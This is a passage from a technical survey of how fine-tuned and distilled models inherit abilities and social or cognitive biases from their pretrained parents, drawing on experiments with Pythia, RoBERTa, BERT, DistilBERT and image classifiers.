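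That damage may also explain why poor parents did so well on familiar cases. Fine-tuning could reshape their vectors to fit the training examples without producing a map that worked for mixed groups. When Yang and Park used a similar penalty to keep each network close to its own earlier vectors, the poor parents could no longer fit the familiar cases well. Accuracy on those cases then ranged from 0.10 to 0.86 and predicted generalization better, with a correlation of 0.67. Someone with several candidate parents could use this method to compare them without unfamiliar test data, although nobody has shown that it works for review classifiers.

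### The same operation on language models

Yang and Park repeated the transplant with Pythia, the family of text-predicting models that Barnett used. Two sizes, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, come in ten versions with different pretraining seeds. Yang and Park invented 400 people, 60 cities and 20 countries, and fine-tuned the models on which city each person lived in and which country each city was in. For 240 of the people, the training text also included two-hop questions, about which country the person lived in. They tested the models on the same question for the other 160 people, which required combining two facts learned separately. The training text contained about 700 distinct facts and two-hop questions, but fine-tuning ran for 7,200 updates, far more than the 96 in the running example.

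After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for the smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 for the larger ones. Guessing would score 0.05. Each figure comes from one fine-tuning run, so the ranges include some chance variation from fine-tuning as well as from the pretrained parents.

Most of the transplant comparisons used four fine-tuning seeds. Copying vectors from the tenth of twelve layers raised the worst small model from 0.22 to 0.40, while a control that held the model close to its own original vectors at that layer reached 0.26. In the larger models, which have 24 layers, copying from layers 20 and 22 beat the control in 22 of 24 comparisons and raised the weaker recipient from 0.28 to between 0.47 and 0.56. Copying from early layers did no better than the control, and too strong a penalty did harm. The researchers chose late layers and a light penalty after an earlier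 attempt with other settings failed, so the method evidently needs some tuning.

One of the two teachers among the larger models scored only 0.30 after ordinary fine-tuning, but Yang and Park chose it because it reached 0.48 when they limited how far its vectors could move. Its vectors still helped both recipients reach about 0.5. A poor score after ordinary fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that the parent lacked the ability the task required, since fine-tuning may have damaged that ability.

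## Do the parent's biases survive fine-tuning?

The grammar experiments showed that a parent can make one rule easier to learn than another, and many people worry that it does the same with social stereotypes. Hugging Face, for example, warns that DistilBERT's bias will affect every fine-tuned version. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) calls this view the bias transfer hypothesis, the idea that stereotypes a model learns in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour on later tasks.

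Wang and Russakovsky (2023) point out in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* that people often treat the answer as obvious but disagree about what it is. Some expect the parent's bias to persist because the classifier uses the parent's features, while others expect the new data to overwrite it because fine-tuning changes those features. Researchers test this by comparing upstream bias, measured in the parent before fine-tuning, with downstream bias, measured in the fine-tuned model's decisions.

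### Biographies and toxic comments

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on two tasks. The first was to predict which of 28 occupations a person has from their online biography. The dataset has over 400,000 biographies with the pronouns removed, though words such as "mother" still hint at the person's gender. The second was to classify whether comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages are toxic, using a dataset of almost 130,000 comments. They trained on about 80% of each dataset, so both training sets were far above the small range.

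For occupations, they measured downstream bias as a ratio:

share of "she" surgeons labelled correctly / share of "he" surgeons labelled correctly,

and likewise for the other 27 occupations. For toxicity, they looked at how often the classifier flagged harmless comments that mentioned one of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim", compared with harmless comments in general.

They measured upstream bias with sentences such as "She is a surgeon". The formula is

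log(p_she / π_she) − log(p_he / π_he),

where p is the probability that the parent gives the sentence and π is the probability when the occupation is hidden. Dividing by π corrects for a parent that simply prefers "he" everywhere. For the identity terms, they had the parent fill in the blank in sentences about, say, a gay person, and a separate classifier scored how negative the 20 likeliest words were.

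They then altered the parent before fine-tuning it, by replacing all its weights with random ones, adding random noise to its embeddings, or applying a debiasing method called SentDebias. This method estimates the directions in which the vectors encode gender and subtracts that part of each vector, multiplied by a chosen strength. The standard strength is 1, and they tried strengths up to 50.

The table shows how closely the pattern of bias across occupations or identity terms matched the pattern from the unaltered parent. A correlation of 1 means the two patterns are the same.

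| Change to the parent | Occupations, upstream | Occupations, downstream | Toxicity, upstream | Toxicity, downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | −0.08 | 0.93 | −0.21 | 0.64 |
| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| SentDebias, strength 50 | 0.87 | 0.96 | – | – |

Without any pretraining (first row), the network ended up with nearly the same occupational biases as RoBERTa, so the biographies alone were enough to produce them. SentDebias reduced the parent's bias, but the classifier still recognised "he" surgeons 1.3 times as often as "she" surgeons.

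The toxicity results are less clear. Networks without pretraining had a somewhat lower typical bias, but their largest biases, such as the one against "gay", were no smaller. These networks were also much less accurate, at 67% compared with 94% for the pretrained ones, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

### What the regression explains

The unaltered parent's upstream bias did correlate with the classifier's downstream bias, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxicity. But web text and online biographies come from the same culture, so both could associate nursing with women without one bias causing the other. To separate the two influences, Steed and colleagues fitted the equation

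log(downstream ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × (upstream bias) + β₂ × (share of "she" biographies) + controls,

where the share is that of each occupation in the fine-tuning data. Across all the pretrained versions, β₁ was −0.018 and β₂ was 0.633. If the share of "she" biographies is 10 percentage points higher, the ratio is therefore higher by a factor of e^0.0633, or about 6.5%. Reducing upstream bias by 0.3, roughly what debiasing achieved for nurses, goes with a change of only 0.5%.

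In the toxicity task, the parent's bias had more influence. The false-positive rate was 3.7% higher when the parent's words for a group were one standard deviation more negative, and 6.3% higher when the share of toxic comments among those mentioning the group rose by 10 points.

Steed and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning data explain most of the variation in downstream bias, but this slightly overstates their results. For the unaltered parent, upstream bias alone accounted for 3% of the variation between occupations, and adding the share of each occupation's biographies that used "she" brought this to 50%. For toxicity, including the fine-tuning data raised the figure from 7% to only 29%, which left most of the variation unexplained. They also used a single copy of RoBERTa, and results from the MultiBERTs suggest that findings about gender bias can depend on which copy is tested.

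### Removing the evidence from the data

Although the share of "she" biographies predicts the bias, changing the share hardly changed the bias. Steed and colleagues discarded biographies until each occupation had equal numbers with each pronoun, and the pattern of bias still had a correlation of 0.94 with the original. They explain that the share is only a proxy, because discarding biographies doesn't change the text of the remaining ones. A classifier could still learn, for example, that people whose biographies mention motherhood are rarely surgeons.

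Baksi, Singh and Joshi (*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, 2024) repeated much of the study with BERT on the same two datasets, and rebalancing the pronouns again made little difference. But when they deleted the 75 words whose vectors were closest to "he" and "she" from the biographies, the pretrained classifier's bias fell for every occupation. This suggests that the content of the biographies mattered more than the proportions of pronouns.

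For toxicity, Steed and colleagues went further and removed every comment that mentioned any of the identity terms. The classifier built from RoBERTa kept almost the same pattern of bias, with a correlation of 0.93. The correlation was only 0.09 for a classifier trained on the same reduced dataset from random starting weights. The RoBERTa classifier even labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, and they suspect that RoBERTa had learned this from pejorative uses of the word on the web.

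Putting these results together gives a pattern that was not in the invented table of polite complaints.

| Starting weights | All comments | No comments with identity terms |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Original bias | Nearly the same bias |
| Random | Partly the same bias | Original pattern gone |

In this case, either the parent or the fine-tuning data can produce much of the bias alone, so removing it requires changing both. Changing only one leaves much of the bias in place, which makes the one that was changed seem unimportant.

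Small training sets often resemble the right-hand column even though no one has removed anything from them. A set of 130,000 comments mentions most large social groups many times, but 1,000 film reviews may never mention some of them. Even a few mentions of a term like "gay" were enough for the network with random weights to learn the usual bias, so it may only matter whether the training set has any relevant examples. The study's main result, that changing the parent makes little difference, comes from the left-hand column and can't be assumed to hold for a training set without relevant examples.

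### Thirty-two biases in judgement

Itzhak and colleagues, whose cross-tuning design the swap test is based on, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned two text-generating models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. Tulu-2 consists largely of conversations, while Flan covers over 1,000 language tasks. They cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu-2.

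They tested these models for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. Each test compares answers to two versions of a question. In the anchoring test, for instance, the model decides what share of a company's testing equipment to assign to a new procedure. The second version begins with an extra question about whether the model intends to assign more than 74%. A score of 0 means the answers to the two versions did not differ systematically, 1 is the strongest possible bias in the human direction, and −1 is the strongest in the opposite direction.

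Judged on all 32 scores together, models with the same parent were more alike than models with the same instruction data. A standard measure of how well a grouping fits, which runs from −1 to 1, gave 0.104 for grouping by parent, 0.028 for instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. The parent clearly mattered more than the instruction data, but 0.104 is still low and the groups overlapped a good deal.

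The average scores for individual biases are more varied than the overall result suggests.

| Parent and instruction data | Framing effect | Loss aversion | Endowment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | 0.52 | 0.19 | −0.55 |
| OLMo, Flan | 0.47 | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| T5, Tulu-2 | 0.13 | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| T5, Flan | 0.11 | −0.02 | −0.18 |

The framing effect (being swayed by how a choice is described) varies with the parent, while loss aversion (weighing losses more heavily than equal gains) varies with the instruction data. The endowment effect (overvaluing what one already owns) is strongly reversed in only one combination of parent and instruction data, as would happen if the two acted jointly. With 32 biases and three seeds, some of these patterns could be due to chance. For example, one combination scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on preference for the status quo when only the seed changed.

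The two parents also differ in architecture, and most of the fine-tuning used LoRA. As a check, Itzhak and colleagues analysed six models that other groups had made from Llama 2 and Mistral by ordinary fine-tuning on Tulu-2 or another set of conversations. These models also grouped mainly by parent.

One result helps explain how this study and the RoBERTa study could both be right. In belief bias, a model judges an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic. On logically valid arguments, neither parent showed much of this bias before fine-tuning, with scores of 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. After fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.20 or −0.23, depending on the dataset, and T5 scored 0.10 or 0.08. The direction of the bias depended on the parent and was the same for both datasets, but nobody could have predicted it from the parents' scores. Itzhak and colleagues suggest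 that pretraining leaves a bias that appears only after fine-tuning.

Debiasing a parent until it passes a test, as Steed and colleagues did, might therefore leave other inherited tendencies unchanged. Their experiment with random weights is stronger evidence against inheritance because it removed everything the parent had learned. That evidence is much better for occupations than for toxicity.

### Why a small set may leave a bias alone

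An argument in Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explains why the size of the training set could matter. Imagine a very simple classifier with one weight for every word. The input x has a 1 for each word that occurs in the review and a 0 for every other word, and y is the correct label. One step of training is

w ← w − η · (predicted probability − y) · x.

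If no training review contains "Afghanistan", its entry in the input x is always 0, so the weight for that word keeps its pretrained value. More generally, training can change the weights only in directions that the examples cover, and a small training set covers fewer directions.

DistilBERT shares most of its weights between words, so training on other words can change how it handles "Afghanistan". But each token has its own embedding, which gets no information from reviews that don't contain that token. The embedding table has about 30,000 entries, and 1,000 reviews of 20 tokens each can contain at most 20,000 different tokens. At least a third of the entries are therefore missing from the reviews, and in practice the share would be much larger.

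Salman and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers, not language models. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which people often appeared with dogs but never with cats. They then fine-tuned it on 970 photographs of cats and dogs without any people. The network was still more likely to answer "dog" if a person was in the photograph, even when fine-tuning could change every layer.

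In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images of animals and vehicles. The parent's training images included tennis balls, which CIFAR-10 lacks. When the researchers pasted a round yellow shape onto the test images, the fine-tuned network's answers shifted towards certain classes. A network trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights did not show this shift. Fine-tuning on as many as 50,000 examples can leave a bias in place if none of them relates to it.

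Whether a bias survives also depends on how much of the parent people fine-tune. Salman and colleagues taught some parents to react to a small yellow square. This reaction carried over to new tasks, with training sets from about 2,000 to 76,000 images, and it was stronger when they trained only the last layer. When they added the square to random fine-tuning images, so that it no longer predicted anything, full fine-tuning removed the reaction but training only the last layer did not.

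### How many examples does it take?

Wang and Russakovsky varied the size of the training set directly, again with images. They made a strongly biased parent by training a network to label faces as men or women. For comparison, they trained other parents to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all the parents to detect features such as earrings or bags under the eyes, and measured the gap in false positives between women and men.

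With 1,024 fine-tuning images, the biased parent made no difference for 7 of the 11 features tested and increased the gap for the other 4. Two of those four were also tested with training sets ranging from 16 images to the full 130,000. The effect of the biased parent had faded by about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eyebags.

The difference between eyebags and earrings resembles what Lovering and colleagues found about shortcuts. Eyebags are harder to recognise and, in this dataset, more closely tied to gender, so a network that already detects gender is more likely to keep using gender to predict them. In a regression across the 11 features, the biased parent also mattered more when the feature was hard to recognise or strongly correlated with gender.

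Networks with random starting weights had smaller gaps, but on small training sets they were also much less accurate. Wang and Russakovsky therefore looked for ways to keep a useful parent and correct the bias through the fine-tuning data. In the eyebags dataset, women made up only 20% of the people with eyebags. The researchers raised this share in a training set of 1,024 images, used it to fine-tune MoCo, a widely used parent, and left the test set unchanged.

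| Women among training faces with eyebags | Accuracy (AUC) | Gap in false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points |

AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random face with eyebags above a random face without them. The table shows that a moderate change to about 1,000 examples can remove most of a bias, whatever its source. The dataset needed stronger changes when it had only 128 images. Some of the original gap must have come from the training data, so MoCo's own bias may have been smaller than that gap.

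Another of their experiments used just 128 images to fine-tune models to recognise household objects in photographs from many countries, including poor ones. Most of the images came from a collection dominated by rich countries, and about 13 (10%) came from the more varied collection used for the test. With this mix, a model whose parent was pretrained on ordinary web photographs scored 8.4%, and one whose parent was pretrained on a geographically diverse collection scored 13.1%. Doubling the varied share to 20%, by replacing about 13 more images, raised the first model's score to 21.7%, a larger gain than changing the parent gave.

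Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023), in *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, also link inheritance to the size of the fine-tuning set. They fine-tuned six image models on COCO, which has over 200,000 labelled images, and on Open Images, which has over 9 million. They then checked whether each model's associations between objects and gender kept the parent's ranking. In five of the six models, the rankings changed more after fine-tuning on Open Images than on COCO. This is weaker evidence than the eyebags experiment because it concerns internal features rather than decisions, the two datasets differ in content as well as size, and neither dataset is small.

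### Starting from a less biased parent

If a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's biases, removing them from the parent might also make the fine-tuned model less biased. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* with hate speech classifiers, which tend to flag harmless sentences that mention groups such as Muslims. One of their training sets had 7,896 posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, so this part of the study falls within the small range.

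In one experiment, researchers first fine-tuned RoBERTa on 22,767 posts from Gab, a social network, with a penalty whenever the classifier relied heavily on the name of a group. They measured this reliance by how much the prediction changed when they removed the name. Then they replaced the classifier's head and fine-tuned the model on Stormfront without the penalty. The table shows how often the final classifiers flagged harmless newspaper sentences about these groups.

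| Parent and treatment | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 26.9% |
| RoBERTa after Gab, no penalty | 23.0% |
| RoBERTa after Gab, with penalty | 18.8% |
| Ordinary RoBERTa, penalty during the Stormfront training | 16.3% |

The second and third rows differ only in the penalty, so some of its benefit survived fine-tuning on nearly 8,000 new examples. Applying the penalty during the final round of training worked slightly better, though those results varied widely between runs. On Stormfront's own test posts, the less biased parent brought no clear improvement, but Jin and colleagues consider that measure less reliable because few of the posts mention the groups.

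They also split the Stormfront posts in half, preparing the parent on one half and fine-tuning it on the other, which had about 3,900 posts. This time the penalty reduced bias on the artificial test sentences but not on the newspaper sentences. The penalty's benefits therefore don't always survive fine-tuning, even when there are fewer examples to overwrite them.

Freezing the encoder can reduce the benefit, even though it keeps the parent's encoder weights unchanged. In the transfer from Gab to Stormfront, freezing the encoder raised the share of flagged newspaper sentences from 18.8% to 35.4%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen encoder limits how well the classifier can learn the new task, so the classifier relies on simple cues such as the names of groups.

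These results are compatible with the failure of SentDebias because the methods change different things. SentDebias subtracts some directions from the parent's vectors, but a classifier can still find other clues to gender. Jin and colleagues trained the whole encoder on a closely related task until it relied less on the names of groups. They found that this reliance stayed low throughout the final training, which may be why the effect lasted.

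### When the weights do not change

Prompting doesn't change the parent's weights, so we would expect the parent's biases to survive prompting much better than fine-tuning, and the evidence supports this.

The 2024 paper *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* tested Mistral, Falcon and Llama models on identifying whom a pronoun refers to. The correlation between a model's original gender bias and its bias when prompted was at least 0.94. It was at least 0.92 when the researchers prompted the models to be fair or biased, and at least 0.97 when they varied the number of examples and how stereotypical those were.

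*Bias after Prompting* (2025) extends the comparison to other groups. In question answering, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age and at least 0.69 for religion. The paper also tests several prompts meant to reduce bias, but none works consistently across models, tasks and groups.

A high correlation doesn't mean the amount of bias stayed the same, since every score could fall by half without changing the correlation. The two measurements are also much more alike than in the studies of classifiers, because a prompted model answers with the same output layer it had after pretraining, whereas a classifier has a new head. Results from prompting are therefore poor evidence about a DistilBERT classifier, even if the prompt contains only a handful of examples.

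### Which biases are likely to survive?

The studies disagree less if what matters is how many training examples bear on the bias, rather than the total number. Hundreds of thousands of biographies contain plenty of evidence about gender and work, and a network can learn the usual stereotypes from them without a pretrained parent. The 350,000 instructions probably contain little that directly teaches or corrects the framing effect, so the parent would have more influence. Similarly, CIFAR-10's 50,000 images include no tennis balls. This explanation is an inference from experiments that differ in many other ways, and none of these studies varied the number of relevant examples for a language model while holding everything else fixed.

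For the review classifier, this suggests that a small training set makes inheritance more likely, but mainly for subjects the reviews rarely mention. If none of the 1,000 reviews mentions Afghanistan, the word's effect on the classifier's output must come from the parent, from related words in the reviews, or from both. If 30 reviews mention it and nearly all of them are unfavourable, they could produce the bias even with an unbiased parent. In either case, a simple first remedy would be to add some favourable reviews of films set in Afghanistan. The results with images are encouraging, but rebalancing failed with the biographies, so the classifier would need to be tested again afterwards.

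## What do DistilBERT and other distilled models show?

Sanh and colleagues made DistilBERT, the parent of the review classifier, by distillation, which means training a smaller model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). The teacher was BERT, so a fault could pass from BERT to DistilBERT and then to the classifier. Distilled models are also useful test cases because researchers can build several small parents of the same size that differ in how they were trained.

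### How DistilBERT learned from BERT

BERT-Base has twelve layers and 110 million parameters. DistilBERT has six layers of the same width, and Sanh and colleagues filled them by copying every second layer of BERT. They then trained the result on BERT's own corpus of books and Wikipedia, again with some words hidden, and combined three losses:

- The word-prediction loss is −log s, where s is the probability that the student gives to the hidden word. BERT learned from the same loss.
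- The output-matching loss is −Σ tᵢ log sᵢ, where tᵢ and sᵢ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to word i, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary.
- The vector-matching loss is 1 − cos(h_student, h_teacher). It is zero when the two models' vectors for a token point in the same direction.

In "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful ___", the word-prediction loss rewards only the word the writer used. BERT gives high probabilities to "day" and "life" and lower ones to words such as "future", "story" and "world", and the output-matching loss trains the student on all of them. To give the less likely words more influence, Sanh and colleagues divided both models' scores by a number T, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. If two words have scores of 4 and 2, the first is normally about 7.4 (e²) times as likely as the second, but only about 2.7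 times as likely when T = 2.

DistilBERT inherits from BERT's weights, outputs and internal vectors before any fine-tuning. To see how much each contributed, Sanh and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured the average score on GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks.

| Change to the training of DistilBERT | Effect on the GLUE average |
|---|---|
| Random starting weights instead of BERT's layers | −3.69 |
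| No output-matching loss | −2.96 |
| No vector-matching loss | −1.46 |
| No word-prediction loss | −0.31 |

Each figure measures the effect of changing one part of the setup while keeping the others, so it isn't a share of BERT's contribution. Dropping word prediction had a small effect, but that doesn't mean learning from text was unimportant, because BERT's outputs already reflect what it learned by predicting words. The version with random starting weights still learned from BERT through the losses, so it isn't a from-scratch control. Outputs also mattered more here than in Yang and Park's transplants, where copying vectors helped but copying outputs did not.

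### What "97%" leaves out

Sanh and colleagues report that DistilBERT retains 97% of BERT's language understanding. This figure is the ratio of the two models' average GLUE scores, 77.0 and 79.5, and the ratio varies widely between tasks.

Two later papers provide scores for checking the gap between DistilBERT and BERT. Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*, fine-tuned both models again with default settings. Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ModernELECTRA*, report scores from a third group that tuned the settings for each task. The table shows how many points lower DistilBERT scored than BERT in each comparison.

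| Task | Training examples | 2019 | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (RTE) | 2,490 | 9.4 | 7.6 | 12.1 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 3,668 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 5,749 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Grammar (CoLA) | 8,551 | 5.0 | – | 2.1 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 67,349 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Matching questions (QQP) | 363,846 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 392,702 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

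RTE and MRPC both have small training sets, but the weaker parent lowers the score far more on RTE in all three comparisons. Training set size alone therefore doesn't predict how much the score drops. It may still matter within a given kind of task. MNLI tests inference, as RTE does, but it has about 158 times as many training examples and a much smaller drop.

Some of the 2019 gaps look too large. DistilBERT's MNLI score is about the same in all three comparisons, but BERT's is 86.7 in the first and between 84.0 and 85.4 in the others. The RTE gap is less precise than it looks, because the test has only 277 questions, so 9.4 points is a difference of 26 questions. By Jordan's formula, the score of a single run with a 35% error rate would vary by about 2.5 points by chance, which is too little to explain gaps of 8 to 12 points in three separate comparisons.

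The 97% also includes points that a model can get without learning anything. Always giving the most common answer on RTE scores about 53%. BERT scores 69.3%, which is 16.3 points higher, and DistilBERT scores 59.9%, which is 6.9 points higher. DistilBERT retains 86% of BERT's score but only 42% of its improvement over guessing. On film reviews, where guessing gets about half right, it retains 98% of the score and 97% of the improvement. On IMDb, a set of longer film reviews with 25,000 training examples, DistilBERT scored 92.8% and BERT 93.5%. The review classifier probably loses little by using the smaller parent, although none of these comparisons used as few as 1,000 reviews.

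Sajjad and colleagues also built a six-layer model without any distillation. They deleted BERT's top six layers and fine-tuned what was left.

| Six-layer parent | RTE | MRPC | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without its top six layers | 64.98 | 80.15 | 83.28 |
| DistilBERT | 60.29 | 85.05 | 83.43 |

The averages are nearly equal, but the truncated model is almost 5 points better on RTE and almost 5 points worse on MRPC. Some of this is noise. For example, deleting BERT's top two layers lowered its RTE score by 5 points, but deleting the top four didn't lower it. Still, two parents with the same average ability can be good at different tasks, so the average is a poor guide to which will do better on a particular one.

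### Small models that never had a teacher

Turc, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Well-Read Students Learn Better*, asked whether a small model needs a teacher during pretraining at all. They took a network with DistilBERT's number and width of layers, gave it random starting weights and pretrained it in the same way as BERT. After ordinary fine-tuning, it averaged 82.8 on six GLUE tasks, compared with 82.3 for DistilBERT. On RTE it scored 63.0 and DistilBERT 60.0. (The DistilBERT figures come from its makers, so the fine-tuning settings may have differed.)

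A network can reach about the same accuracy by learning from the same kind of text on its own, so DistilBERT's accuracy is weak evidence that it inherited anything specific to BERT. That network and DistilBERT might still make different mistakes, which these scores don't measure.

A teacher helped more when it was used after the student's pretraining. Turc and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Base on each task, then trained their pretrained student to match BERT-Base's probabilities on the same training texts. The average score rose to 84.4 and the RTE score to 66.7, with no RTE labels beyond the original 2,490.

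Other students had no pretraining and learned only from a fine-tuned BERT-Large. For book reviews, this teacher was fine-tuned on 50,000 labelled reviews and then labelled up to 8 million more. Its students did 3% better on average than students with pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning. On RTE, where the teacher labelled 1.3 million sentence pairs from related tasks, the students without pretraining did 8% worse on average. So a teacher's answers can replace pretraining if there are enough of them on text similar enough to the task's. When the teacher labelled 1.7 million paragraphs of Wikipedia instead of book reviews, its students did 1.8% worse than networks trained directly on the labelled reviews.

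Most of what a small model gains from pretraining is in its layers, not its word embeddings. Turc and colleagues pretrained only the embeddings of small student models before training them to imitate a teacher. On MNLI, this gave less than 24% of the benefit of pretraining the whole network. A classifier fine-tuned from a small pretrained model therefore inherits mainly ways of combining words.

### Shortcuts in smaller models

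Average accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a model relies on shortcuts. In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (2021), Du, Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and several six-layer models on MNLI, then tested them on HANS, the set of questions that exposes the word-overlap shortcut. Guessing scores 50% on HANS, and each figure is an average of three runs.

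| Parent | Ordinary MNLI questions | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, twelve layers | 84.2% | 59.8% |
| DistilBERT | 82.3% | 51.2% |
| BERT without its top six layers | 80.8% | 51.6% |
| Six-layer model pretrained without a teacher | 81.6% | 52.2% |

DistilBERT scores 1.9 points lower than BERT on ordinary questions and 8.6 points lower on HANS, a test of reliance on shortcuts, where it is barely better than guessing. Du and colleagues conclude that compression plays a significant role in this. But all three six-layer models they tested did about equally badly, including one trained without a teacher, so the loss seems to come mostly from having half as many layers. Results on two other tasks were mixed. Measured relative to BERT, DistilBERT was slightly more prone to shortcuts than the six-layer model without a teacher in fact-checking, but slightly less prone in matching questions. All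 these training sets were far larger than this report's small range.

A student model may still rely on shortcuts even if its teacher avoids them. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) trained teachers of various sizes with eight methods for discouraging shortcuts, some of which reduce the influence of training examples that a deliberately weak model already gets right. They then distilled each teacher into smaller students, using two large text datasets (MNLI and QQP) and two image datasets.

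On average, the students scored 5.1 points lower than their teachers on ordinary test questions and 7.3 points lower on questions where shortcuts fail. Cheng and colleagues also trained models of the students' size with the same debiasing methods but no teacher. Having a teacher raised accuracy on ordinary questions by about 1.4 points and made almost no difference on questions where shortcuts fail. A better teacher didn't always help. In one comparison without debiasing, a larger teacher increased the smallest student's gap between the two kinds of question from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

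They tried three remedies, and the table shows how far the students still trailed their teachers.

| Method | Ordinary questions | Questions where shortcuts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Training data with fewer shortcuts | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| Distillation in several small steps | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Starting from the teacher's weights | 4.7 | 6.5 |

Copying BERT's weights did more for DistilBERT's average accuracy than any other way of transferring what BERT had learned. In these experiments on resistance to shortcuts, copying weights helped least and better data helped most. The experiments differ from DistilBERT's in many ways, including that the students learned a single task from a fine-tuned teacher, but they give little reason to expect a model to inherit its parent's resistance to shortcuts through copied weights.

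### Does a student inherit its teacher's biases?

If a student and its teacher have the same bias, the student may have inherited it or learned it from the same data. A good test compares the student with one trained without the teacher and, ideally, with another trained with a different teacher. Ojha, Li and colleagues made both comparisons in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022), although they studied image classifiers trained on a very large set of photographs.

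One teacher model had learned to ignore changes of colour, and gave the same answer before and after such a change for 92.5% of photographs. A student trained without a teacher did so for 71.3%. A student trained to match the teacher's outputs did so for 82.1%, even though its training included no recoloured photographs. This percentage dropped considerably when the teacher had no special training on colour. Since changing the teacher changed the student's behaviour, the student had inherited that behaviour, and only the teacher's outputs could have transmitted it.

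Students also inherited their teachers' weaknesses, but less strongly. Ojha and colleagues altered photographs to fool one teacher model. The photographs fooled a student trained without a teacher 44.2% of the time, and students trained by that teacher between 48% and 52% of the time. When the teacher was a transformer and the student an older type of network, training with the teacher made no clear difference to how often the student was fooled.

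The evidence on language models is less well controlled. In *Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing*, Hessenthaler, Strubell and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT three times on MNLI and distilled each result into student models with 1 to 12 layers. In one test, the models had to judge whether "woman bought a car" follows from "physician bought a car". The correct answer is that it can't be determined, but a biased model's answer changes with the occupation and the gender.

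Student models mostly had biases similar to their teachers', and those with 6 to 12 layers were often more biased. In most tests, bias was strongest in students with 4 layers. Even smaller students were usually less biased, but also much less accurate. Hessenthaler and colleagues present this as evidence against an earlier claim that compression makes models fairer, and suggest that models with limited capacity rely more on biases in the data.

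Capacity can't be the whole explanation, since a 12-layer student is as large as its teacher. In the main experiment, however, the students started from random weights and had only MNLI and the teacher to learn from. The comparison also didn't include a student trained on MNLI without a teacher, so it can't show whether the students inherited a bias from the teacher or learned it from the same 393,000 MNLI examples. The choice of starting weights had a large effect on the bias scores, so inheritance through the weights is probably important too. On STS-B, which has 5,749 training examples, students with random starting weights performed so poorly that the main comparison leaves them out.

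Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied DistilBERT in *Why Knowledge Distillation Amplifies Gender Bias and How to Mitigate*. They repeated its training on 30% of the original corpus, varying the number of layers and the losses. They measured each version's upstream bias as how much closer the vectors for words about careers, mathematics or science were to those for male names and pronouns than to those for female ones. A score of 0 means no difference.

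Versions with fewer layers had higher bias scores (correlation −0.82). Removing the output-matching loss lowered the average bias score from 0.992 to 0.670 and the GLUE average from 76.7 to 75.2, so training on BERT's outputs seems to pass on both useful knowledge and stereotypes. But the average bias score combines six tests, and their scores changed in different directions. One fell from 1.428 to 0.139, while two others rose by about 0.25 and 0.32.

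Ahn and colleagues found a gentler remedy. Whenever a word such as "he" or "she" appeared, they replaced the student's input vector with a mixture,

x = λ · x_he + (1 − λ) · x_she,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1, and mixed the teacher's outputs for the two words in the same proportion. This lowered the bias score to 0.738 without lowering the GLUE average. They did not test whether it made fine-tuned classifiers' decisions less biased. After the RoBERTa experiments, in which debiasing the parent barely affected the choice of occupation, nobody should assume that it would.

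The best evidence on decisions comes from Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2024), in *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT*. In a small cross-tuning experiment, they fine-tuned both models on two equally large sets of biographies, drawn from a collection of 217,197 that covers 28 occupations. One set kept the original imbalance between men and women in each occupation, and the other had equal numbers.

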